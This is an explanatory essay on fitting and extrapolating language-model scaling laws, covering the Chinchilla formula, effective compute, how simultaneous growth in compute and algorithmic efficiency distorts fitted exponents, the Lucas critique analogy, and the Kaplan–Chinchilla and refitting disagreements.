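# Extrapolating fitted scaling-law exponents when compute, data and algorithms change together

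## What is a fitted scaling law, and what is bundled into its constants?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates a model's prediction error or ability to the resources used to train it. The best-known examples are for language models, which learn to predict text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted such formulas to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found smooth trends, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. AI developers have since used scaling laws to plan large training runs from small ones, and forecasters have used them to project the abilities of models several years ahead. Developers can hold nearly everything except scale constant when planning their next run, but over the years a forecast covers, training budgets, datasets and algorithms all change together.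 The formula's exponent, which determines how fast error falls, was fitted to one particular mix of these changes.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss, measured in nats per token, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 14% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.69 to about 18%.

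N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. D is the number of tokens the model trains on, and C, the training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the whole run. Kaplan and colleagues estimated C by counting the operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The total is about six, so C ≈ 6ND.

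A power law has the form y = a·x^(−k). Doubling x multiplies y by 2^(−k), whatever the starting point, and on log-log axes the curve is a straight line of slope −k. Extending that line beyond the fitted data assumes that the slope stays the same. The slope can differ between ranges of scale, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

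### The Chinchilla formula

The form most later work starts from comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula is usually named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test the paper's conclusions. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute.

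E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited resources because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on finite data. A and B set how large the penalties are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though later researchers dispute them. For a model with Chinchilla's size and training data, the published values give a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 nats. About an eighth of that is reducible loss, which more resources can remove.

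To get from this formula to a law in compute alone, suppose the budget C is fixed. Then D = C/(6N), and a bigger model has to make do with fewer tokens:

L − E = A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best split, at which αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two penalties therefore stay in the same proportion at every budget. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

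Putting this N back into A/N^α produces C to the power −αβ/(α+β), and putting D into B/D^β produces the same power. So for compute-optimal models, those that split their budget in the best way,

L − E ∝ C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α+β)

With the published values, κ = 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Equivalently, 1/κ = 1/α + 1/β, which makes κ only about half of α or β, because extra compute has to be split between parameters and tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same optimum and notes that, because α and β are nearly equal, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the compute budget. With the published values, a tenfold larger budget raises it by about a quarter.

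### What the size of an exponent means

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/κ) times as much compute. At κ = 0.154 that is about 90 times, with nearly 8 times as many parameters and 12 times as many tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 for small models of a modern transformer design, which raises the compute needed to about 1,700 times. If compute grows a thousandfold, the reducible loss falls by about 65% with an exponent of 0.154 and by about 47% with 0.093.

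Kaplan and colleagues published a compute exponent of 0.050 in 2020, which means that halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses this figure to argue that returns to scale diminish severely. But the 2020 formula has no irreducible term, so the million-fold increase halves the whole loss, including any part that no model could remove. An exponent for the whole loss is always smaller than one for the reducible part of the same curve. On the Chinchilla curve, for example, the whole loss has a slope of about 0.05 where the loss is near 2.5 nats.

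### One recipe at several sizes, or many models over many years

Researchers obtain exponents in two different ways. One is to choose a training recipe, meaning everything about training except scale, and use it to train models of several sizes. The slope of the fitted line is then a fixed-recipe exponent. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, varying the width and keeping depth in proportion. Every model had the same dataset and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). They chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, by a rule fitted to trial runs at eleven widths. Then they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a line through the lowest losses reached at each level of compute.

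The other way is to collect models that different organisations published over several years and fit a curve through them. This gives a reduced-form exponent, which includes the effects of whatever changed along with compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this with about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a 2020 model could count as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters. Most of their variants drop E, because they could not estimate it well from the data.

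Other reduced-form studies use test scores in place of loss. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They regressed the log odds of a correct answer, corrected for guessing, on training compute, with separate terms for release period and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log odds by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Among major developers, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half of models and 0.47 for the larger half, so a single slope averages rather different slopes even after accounting for date and developer.

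### What each kind of exponent absorbs

In a fixed-recipe fit the recipe is constant, and the constants describe that recipe only. In a reduced-form fit the recipe varies from model to model, and any part of the variation that lines up with compute ends up in the exponent unless another term in the regression captures it. Readers often can't tell what went in. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and found that 40 described the training setup, 28 the curve fitting, and only 19 came with analysis code. The main ingredients are these:

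- Data mixture: the Chinchilla runs drew 45% of their text from a collection of web pages and 30% from books, with news, code, Wikipedia and a second web collection called C4 making up the rest. Another mixture has another irreducible loss, and possibly another slope. The choice of dataset doesn't by itself explain the gap between 0.154 and 0.093, though. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the Chinchilla team's C4 runs with α and β both at 0.353, which implies κ of about 0.176, and the runs behind the 0.093 figure used C4 too. Among published models, newer and larger ones often have better-filtered data as well, and a regression on compute can mistake the filtering for scale.

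- Tokenizer: loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that cuts text into longer chunks leaves more to predict in each one and raises the loss without making the model any worse. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their scale constants depend on vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning. Comparing models with different tokenizers adds this difference to the scatter, or to the slope if tokenizers changed as models grew.

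- Tuning: Hoffmann and colleagues found that a learning-rate schedule more than 25% too long for the run noticeably worsened the result. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) handles the problem by fitting the formula only to the best configuration found for each pair of N and D. If the search is less thorough for large models, which cost more to tune, the fitted slope comes out too shallow.

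- Optimizer: this is the rule that turns errors into changes of the parameters. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) compares SGD, a simple rule, with Adam, the common choice for language models. The course of training differs between them, but the best attainable loss falls with the amount of data at the same exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also saw little difference in slope. On this evidence the optimizer mostly moves the level of the curve.

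- Size-to-data ratio: κ is the slope for developers who split their budget optimally. Gopher had about one token per parameter, Chinchilla 20. The ratio of 20 is best only for the lowest training loss at a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and many developers deliberately train small models far beyond it because small models are cheaper to run. Samples of published models mix all these habits.

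- Test set: when Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on kinds of text other than the training text, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and otherwise improved in step. A benchmark score is further removed from loss, and its slope belongs to that benchmark.

- The passage of time: this enters only the reduced-form fits. Models from later years have more compute and also better methods, and a line through them with no term for the date assigns both to compute. Trends over time have the opposite problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, on which the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. That annual gain contains the growth of compute along with every improvement in data and method.

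*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that, even with the recipe fixed, the Chinchilla formula predicted larger runs less well as the gap in compute between them and the runs used to fit it widened.

### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Forecasters put better methods and more compute on one scale by converting the methods into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure for this called the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers measure a model's performance at training compute C, first with the old method and then with the improved one. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the improved one. The gain is C′/C.

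Suppose that with 10^24 FLOP, the old method reaches a reducible loss of 0.30 and the new one reaches 0.27. If the old method's exponent is 0.154, it would need (0.30/0.27)^(1/0.154), or about 2, times as much compute to reach 0.27. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain, so the new model's effective compute is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the exponent were 0.093, the same drop in loss would count as a gain of about 3.1. A smaller exponent gives a larger gain for the same drop in loss, so an error in the exponent leads to an error in the estimate of effective compute.

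The same conversion can express the effect of release date as an equivalent change in compute. Mertens and colleagues divided the effect of release period in their regression, 0.69, by the compute slope, 0.79, and raised 10 to the result. This gave a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency between models from around early 2023 and those from around late 2024. Dividing the same effect by 0.47, the slope for the larger models of major developers, would have given a gain of about 30-fold. On MATH Level 5, a test of hard mathematics problems, their method gave an 11-fold gain.

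*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines both kinds of evidence. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It estimates the compute slope by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and the trend over time by comparing models from different years. It attributes growth in the time horizon beyond what compute explains at that slope to algorithmic progress, which it puts at about 3.5-fold a year. This estimate is rough because the slope comes from only two families.

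Forethought, citing Epoch AI's estimates in January 2025, put growth in training compute at 4x a year and algorithmic gains at 3x a year, which multiply to 12x a year in effective compute. Epoch AI points out that such estimates of algorithmic gains also count better data. Multiplying the two factors assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. But some improvements change the slope of the scaling curve, so Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. It has a single value only when the old and new curves are parallel.

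## When does one exponent still hold if everything grows at once?

If the old and new scaling curves are parallel, effective compute is A·C, where C is compute and A is the efficiency of current methods, measured as their compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. (This A is not the constant A in the Chinchilla formula.) From this product we can derive what forecasters measure when they fit a line to years in which both A and C grew.

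### The exponent that joint growth produces

Suppose that reducible loss R follows

R = K·(A·C)^(−κ)

where κ is the fixed-recipe exponent and K is a constant. In logarithms,

ln R = ln K − κ·ln A − κ·ln C

Now let ln C rise by g_C every year and ln A by g_A. In the time it takes ln C to rise by one unit, which is 1/g_C years, ln A rises by g_A/g_C. Replacing ln A with a constant plus (g_A/g_C)·ln C gives

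ln R = constant − κ(1 + g_A/g_C)·ln C

Plotting loss against compute alone therefore gives a straight line with an exponent of κ(1 + g_A/g_C), called the reduced-form exponent, rather than κ. It exceeds κ whenever methods are improving, and the line fits perfectly however much of the slope comes from better methods. The exponent stays the same if compute and efficiency both start growing half as fast, but if only one of them changes pace, the old exponent no longer holds.

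Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1× a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of efficiency growth between about 2.8× and 4× a year, so 3× is a reasonable round figure. These rates give g_C = ln 4.1 = 1.41 and g_A = ln 3 = 1.10, so the fitted exponent is 1.78 times κ, or 0.274 if κ is 0.154. A reader who took 0.274 for the return to compute alone would conclude that halving the reducible loss takes 13 times the compute, when it takes 90 times if methods stay fixed.

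The ratio of the growth rates has probably changed before. Epoch AI also tracked frontier models, those among the ten largest when released. Their compute grew 6.9× a year in data ending in June 2020, but 4.2× a year after 2018. If efficiency grew 3× a year throughout, the fitted exponent would have risen from about 1.57κ to 1.77κ, even though each recipe scaled as before. The fitted exponent rises when compute growth slows because methods improve more during each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI warns that the date and size of the 2018 slowdown depend on choices such as which outliers to exclude.

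### Three ways to extend the same trend

Suppose compute growth now falls to 2× a year. This case is hypothetical but not extreme. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing only 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. Developers can outpace the supply of chips for a while by training for longer, but they can't lengthen their runs indefinitely. Longer runs contributed about a third of the scaling since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2× a year.

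The pace of progress, measured as the yearly fall in ln R, is κ(g_A + g_C). It is 2.51κ before compute growth slows from 4.1× to 2× a year. If efficiency growth slows in proportion, from 3× to about 1.7× a year, both terms shrink by the factor ln 2/ln 4.1, and the pace falls to 49% of its former value. If efficiency keeps growing 3× a year, the pace is (0.69 + 1.10)κ, or 71% of its former value.

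κ cancels out of both percentages, and neither depends on loss being the thing measured. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives the general version. For any smooth function Y = F(A·C), the growth rate of Y equals (g_C + g_A) times an elasticity, which is the percentage change in Y for a 1% change in compute with methods held constant. If F is a power law, the elasticity is constant and the same 49% and 71% apply. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, found that the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. On the growth rates above, the slowdown would stretch that to 14 months if efficiency slowed too, and to 10 months if it didn't.

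Nothing in the earlier data favours one of these outcomes over the other. As long as ln A and ln C both rise along straight lines, every combination of κ and g_A with the same κ(g_A + g_C) predicts the same losses. An exponent of 0.274 with no improvement in methods would have produced the same history as 0.154 with 3× a year, and so would 0.093 with nearly 16× a year. The choice of horizontal axis therefore settles the forecast, and each choice amounts to a different assumption about efficiency:

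| Axis along which the forecaster extends the trend | What efficiency growth must do when compute growth drops to 2× a year | Pace of progress | Reducible loss left after five years (κ = 0.154) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Speed up to about 6× a year | 100% | 14% |
| Training compute, with the fitted exponent of 0.274 | Slow to about 1.7× a year | 49% | 39% |
| Effective compute, with a separate forecast of efficiency | Whatever the forecaster assumes; here it stays at 3× | 71% | 25% |

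All three are in use. METR's simple extrapolation of the time horizon is exponential in calendar time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the same data but uses effective compute, on the grounds that compute, labour and data will not keep growing at their past rates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes time-horizon growth proportional to compute growth, because in its model experimental compute produces the efficiency gains.

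Calendar time can be a better guide to progress than any one input if the many things that speed progress up and slow it down roughly cancel. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held for decades in roughly this way. But the factors would have to keep cancelling after the slowdown, which in this example would require efficiency growth to double from 3× to 6× a year just as compute became scarcer. Most people who extrapolate a trend over time accept that a collapse in investment would end it, so a moderate fall would probably slow it.

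The 49% figure doesn't depend on how fast efficiency has been growing, because everything slows by the same factor. The 71% figure does, and estimates of that rate vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by 16× or 60× a year, depending on how it combines the levels, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200× for the following year. If efficiency keeps growing at its old rate, progress after the slowdown is 66% as fast as before when that rate is 2×, 83% when it is 16× and 87% when it is 60×. Catch-up progress may be faster than progress at the frontier, so the higher figures are best treated as an upper range.

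### What has to stay the same

A single fitted exponent carries over to later years only if better methods multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale and the ratio between the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency stays constant. Data and model size must also grow along the same path as before, and the metric and its floor must not change. Each violation causes a different kind of forecast error.

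*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests a method that adds parameters to a model partway through training. Its fitted curves give a compute-equivalent gain over ordinary training that rises from 1.6× at 10^20 FLOP, where the main series of runs ends, to 2.7× at 10^25 FLOP, about the budget of a modern training run. A forecaster who measured 1.6× on small models and applied it to large ones would be too pessimistic, or too optimistic if the gain instead shrank as models grew. These errors can be very large over long ranges. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360× by extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, but their estimate ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they varied the assumed gap between the exponents of transformers and LSTMs, an older design.

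Scale-dependent improvements can also put the outcome between the 49% and 71% cases. If part of the measured efficiency growth happened only because models were getting bigger, that part will slow along with compute growth. If half of the efficiency growth depended on scale in this way, progress would fall to about 60% of its former rate, even if researchers kept finding new methods as fast as before.

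If the ratio between the growth rates changes, the direction of the error depends on which rate slows. If compute slows and efficiency doesn't, a line drawn against compute is too pessimistic, forecasting 49% when the true figure is 71%. If methods stop improving while compute keeps growing 4.1× a year, the line is too optimistic. It predicts no slowdown, but the actual pace drops to 56%.

The compute exponent assumes that both penalties in the Chinchilla formula shrink together, so the way data and model size grow matters. A developer who enlarges the model but leaves the data at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens keeps a data penalty of about 0.16 nats however large the model gets, so the curve flattens and a straight line is too optimistic. Something like this may have happened with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained at three sizes on the same body of text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under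 Compute Slowdowns* found that gains in time horizon levelled off somewhat among the largest models in its sample. When it replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, the share of variation that a common slope explained rose from 0.906 to 0.949. A constant departure from the best split between data and model size is fairly harmless because it mostly moves the line up or down. A shortage of data is a common reason for the departure to change.

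*Skaling* (2026) used several formulas to predict 112 high-compute training runs from runs that used less compute. Near the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, a simple power law fitted at one fixed ratio of tokens to parameters had an average error of 0.77%. That was lower than the error of any formula covering all ratios, including the Chinchilla formula, which was off by 3.47%. But the simple law needs a separate fit for every ratio, so it can't predict what happens when developers move from one ratio to another.

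The assumed floor can cause a less visible error. Suppose the real irreducible loss is 1.80 nats and a forecaster subtracts 1.69. The measured slope will be 78% of the true exponent when the loss is 2.2 nats but only 56% at 1.94, so a line fitted to the earlier points will overestimate later improvement. An assumed floor that is too high causes the opposite error.

Test scores can't exceed 100%, so a rising straight line fitted to them must eventually predict scores that are too high. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied models during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. A straight line in log compute and an S-shaped curve fitted the scores about equally well, but their predictions diverged beyond the fitted range. Which of them predicted later scores better varied between training runs and between tests.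 The fitted data didn't show when the straight line would start to predict too high.

A metric can also start to depend on something the plot leaves out. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Training compute stayed on roughly the same 5× trend. A line through the non-reasoning models would have predicted far too little progress, because developers had changed their methods.

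### The Lucas critique

Economists had the general form of this problem with their forecasting models. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that fitted relations between economic quantities depend on how people decide what to buy, produce and invest, and that those decisions depend on the policies people expect. A change of policy therefore changes the fitted relations, so a model estimated under the old policy can't predict the effects of a new one. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

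His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that high inflation tends to go with low unemployment. Lucas imagined suppliers who see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price is higher than they expected, they put some of the rise down to stronger demand for the product and make more of it. Over the whole economy this gives

output = trend + s·(inflation − expected inflation)

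While average inflation stays constant, so do expectations, and the data show a stable trade-off in which each extra point of inflation comes with s percent more output. If a government permanently raises inflation to use this trade-off, it gets no lasting gain, because suppliers come to expect the higher rate and the term in brackets returns to zero. Expected inflation barely varied in the sample, so its effect became part of the regression's constant. The growth ratio g_A/g_C becomes part of a fitted scaling exponent in much the same way.

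Lucas did not deny that the economic models of the time predicted the next few quarters quite well, since forecasters kept adjusting the constants in their equations to match recent errors. He argued that this success was no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. Similarly, a forecaster who refits the scaling trend to each year's new models may predict the next year's models well as long as compute keeps growing and methods keep improving as before, but that record is weak evidence about what would happen in a slowdown.

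The comparison with Lucas is limited because his mechanism was expectations, and the loss of a model trained on a fixed recipe doesn't depend on what anyone expects next year's budget to be. κ is therefore a better candidate for a stable constant than the reduced-form exponent, though it can still vary between recipes. Developers' decisions affect the other term. They choose how much compute to use for experiments, how long to train small models, and which inefficiencies are worth a researcher's time. These choices can change when compute becomes scarce, but progress won't necessarily slow, because a laboratory that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to look for savings. Lucas's remedy was to estimate how the fitted constants depend on the policy in force. The equivalent for scaling is to measure κ with the recipe fixed and then model how g_A responds to g_C.

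### Does the law travel because it ignores the details?

Scaling laws have stayed useful through large changes in chips, number formats and model designs, which seems to count against the argument so far. Lu (2026) offers an explanation in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, interpreting the C in the law as "logical compute", the work that a dense model (one using all its parameters for every token) would need at a single numerical precision, regardless of how the hardware carries it out. The energy a training run uses is its logical compute divided by its efficiency in logical operations per joule, which depends on chips, low-precision arithmetic, architecture and software. Lu argues that improving any of these reduces the energy needed to move along the curve without shifting the curve itself.

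Lu then assumes that efficiency doubles at a steady rate while the yearly energy budget stays constant. With Lu's illustrative exponent of 0.063, the formula implies that reducible loss falls over ten years by about 14% if efficiency never improves, about 25% if it doubles every two years, and about 31% if it doubles every 16 months. As in the joint-growth result, progress over time depends on the doubling rate as well as the exponent.

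The argument is convincing for changes in how computers execute a given training run. A faster chip or better communication between chips lets a developer perform more operations. This raises g_C but gives no reason for κ to change, so a forecaster who counts operations can largely ignore how the hardware performed them.

Better training methods, however, lower the loss that a given number of operations can reach. Lu includes algorithmic gains in the efficiency of converting resources into logical compute. On that reading, a modern model's logical compute is the compute the reference design would have needed to match it, which is the same as effective compute. The law then holds under better methods partly by definition, because any shift of the curve counts as more logical compute. But published compute figures are counts of actual operations, so a forecaster still has to estimate A to convert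 them and forecast g_A to extend the trend. The choice between 49% and 71% therefore remains open.

Lu presents the paper as an interpretation, without new experiments, and limits it mainly to pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Lu only hypothesizes that reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use follow similarly portable laws.

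## How much does the exponent depend on how the curve was fitted?

Estimating κ with a fixed recipe removes the effect of changing methods, but the result still depends on which models the researchers train, what they count as a parameter, which formula they fit and when they let the fitting program stop. The best-known disagreement about scaling laws, between Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), came largely from such choices.

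### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as a developer's compute budget C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would then train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, roughly C^0.5, or 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. At Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

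Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that two differences between the studies can produce most of this gap. Kaplan and colleagues used small models and left embedding parameters out of their counts. These parameters form the table that converts each token into a list of numbers. The table grows only with the model's width, so it makes up much of a small model but little of a large one. At the size where embeddings are half of all parameters, doubling the non-embedding parameters raises the total by only 63%. Counting only the non-embedding parameters therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster than it does.

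To test the explanation, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for 20 models. The smallest had 790 non-embedding parameters and the largest had 1.58 billion, nearly the same range as in the 2020 paper. A power law fitted to the most compute-efficient points gave an exponent close to 0.73, although the formula itself implies about 0.5.

Porian and colleagues (2024) trained real models and found further causes. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) lists these as how FLOP were counted, how the optimizer was tuned, and warmup, the initial period of training when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan and colleagues kept warmup at a constant length, which takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one and so puts small runs at a disadvantage. Correcting all three lowered the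 exponent for model size from about 0.88 to about 0.50.

When Li and colleagues refitted Porian's data, excluding embeddings from the parameter count changed the law substantially, especially at larger scales, but excluding them from the compute count hardly mattered. The exponent of 0.73 was a reasonable local slope for models of Kaplan's size, with parameters counted as Kaplan did, but it failed when developers extended it to much larger models.

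### Refitting Chinchilla's own runs

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and the five constants of the Chinchilla formula came from the third. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the size, compute and loss of 245 runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. They dropped five outliers and fitted the same formula again:

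| | E | A | B | α | β | κ | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | about 90× |
| Refitted constants | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.178 | about 49× |

The runs were the same, so the difference came from the fitting. A fitting program adjusts the constants until further changes barely reduce the error. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made each improvement so small that the program stopped early. One of their lead authors later confirmed this. Rounding was a second problem, because using 0.28 for the data exponent instead of 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a run of 10^11 tokens.

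The original constants implied that Chinchilla should have been trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but its developers had used 20, based on their other two methods. The refitted constants give about 20, which removes the contradiction. The second of those methods, Approach 2, trains several model sizes at each compute budget and fits a parabola to their losses to find the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in this fit, including one that arises when the chosen sizes aren't centred on the best one.

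Hoffmann and colleagues also reported an implausibly narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent with which the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, and their own 80% interval was about 0.05 wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) refitted the curve to 115 points read from the chart by a different method and found an interval 0.045 wide, with a central estimate of about 0.50. The tiny interval reappeared when every repeat of the fit started from the constants already found, because the fitting program then barely changed them.

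The refitted curve has a larger κ but also a higher floor, so it isn't more optimistic overall. For a compute-optimal run with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, the refitted constants predict a loss of 1.86 nats and the published ones 1.77. A forecaster who used the refitted κ with the published floor would be taking the more optimistic value from each fit.

### Equally good fits with different forecasts

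A better fitting program doesn't necessarily remove the uncertainty, because different constants can match the same runs equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and runs from Llama 3. They used the standard procedure, which starts the program from thousands of different guesses and keeps the best result. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest run's compute, or about four years of growth if training compute grows 4.1× a year. The most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss, depending on the set of runs.

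Some of this spread comes from poor optimization, because the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But in an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the range of forecasts from all near-best fits. Their method calculates guaranteed limits on that range by ruling out regions of possible constants, whereas the usual method only samples possible constants.

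The choice of formula matters less when the training runs cover more combinations of model size and data amount. *Skaling* compared the Chinchilla formula with one that also lets model size and data interact, as Kaplan's did. When fitted to a full grid of sizes and data amounts, the two formulas had nearly equal errors on the most distant runs. When fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the Chinchilla formula had about six times the other's error.

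### What a wrong exponent costs

Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute that a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule if the Chinchilla formula were true. They first calculate the loss L that results from spending a budget C according to Kaplan's rule. Then they find the smallest budget that could have reached the same loss with the best split. With the published Chinchilla constants, this is

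C_best(L) = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

where 6.5 is 1/κ. The waste factor is

M(C) = C / C_best(L)

At 10^24 FLOP, for example, Kaplan's rule gives 1.2 trillion parameters and about 140 billion tokens. The penalty for finite size is only 0.03 nats, but the penalty for finite data is 0.31, so the reducible loss is 0.34. A well-divided budget of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP would reach the same loss, which makes the waste about 18-fold. The table also shows the result of replacing the published constants with the refitted ones:

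| Training compute | Model and data under Kaplan's rule | Waste, published constants | Waste, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 3.4× | 2.2× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 18× | 8× |
| 10^26 FLOP | 34 trillion parameters, 480 billion tokens | 130× | 39× |

The waste grows because the rule provides too little data. Tokens grow only as C^0.27 under the rule, so the data penalty shrinks as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or about C^(−0.076). This exponent is only half the size of the one for reducible loss under the best split. Once the data penalty dominates, a developer who followed the rule would measure a compute exponent of about 0.076 and might conclude that returns to compute were much poorer than they are.

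Gundlach and colleagues assume the published constants are correct, but using the refit instead cuts the estimated waste at 10^26 FLOP by more than two thirds, as the last column shows. The formula may also underestimate the losses of badly undertrained models. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. Kaplan's rule gives even fewer tokens per parameter, about 0.12 at 10^24 FLOP. The larger figures in the table are hypothetical, since developers had changed rules long before anyone trained a model with 34 trillion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues count the change of rule as algorithmic progress, but they note that it is unclear which rule the developers of many models followed.

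### Leaving out the irreducible loss

Leaving out the floor, as Kaplan and colleagues did, lowers the exponent, and a simple case shows by how much. Suppose a model has unlimited size and its loss follows the published Chinchilla constants:

L = 1.69 + 410.7/D^0.28

With 10^9 tokens the loss is 2.93 nats, and with 10^11 it is 2.03. On log-log axes, the line through these two points has a slope of

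log(2.93/2.03) / log(100) ≈ 0.08

The true exponent is 0.28, but the slope measured at any point on the curve is that exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that is still reducible. That share shrinks as the token count grows, and between 10^11 and 10^13 tokens the slope is only 0.03. Extending the line fitted at smaller token counts to 10^13 tokens would predict a loss of 1.41, which is below the irreducible loss. The formula gives 1.78.

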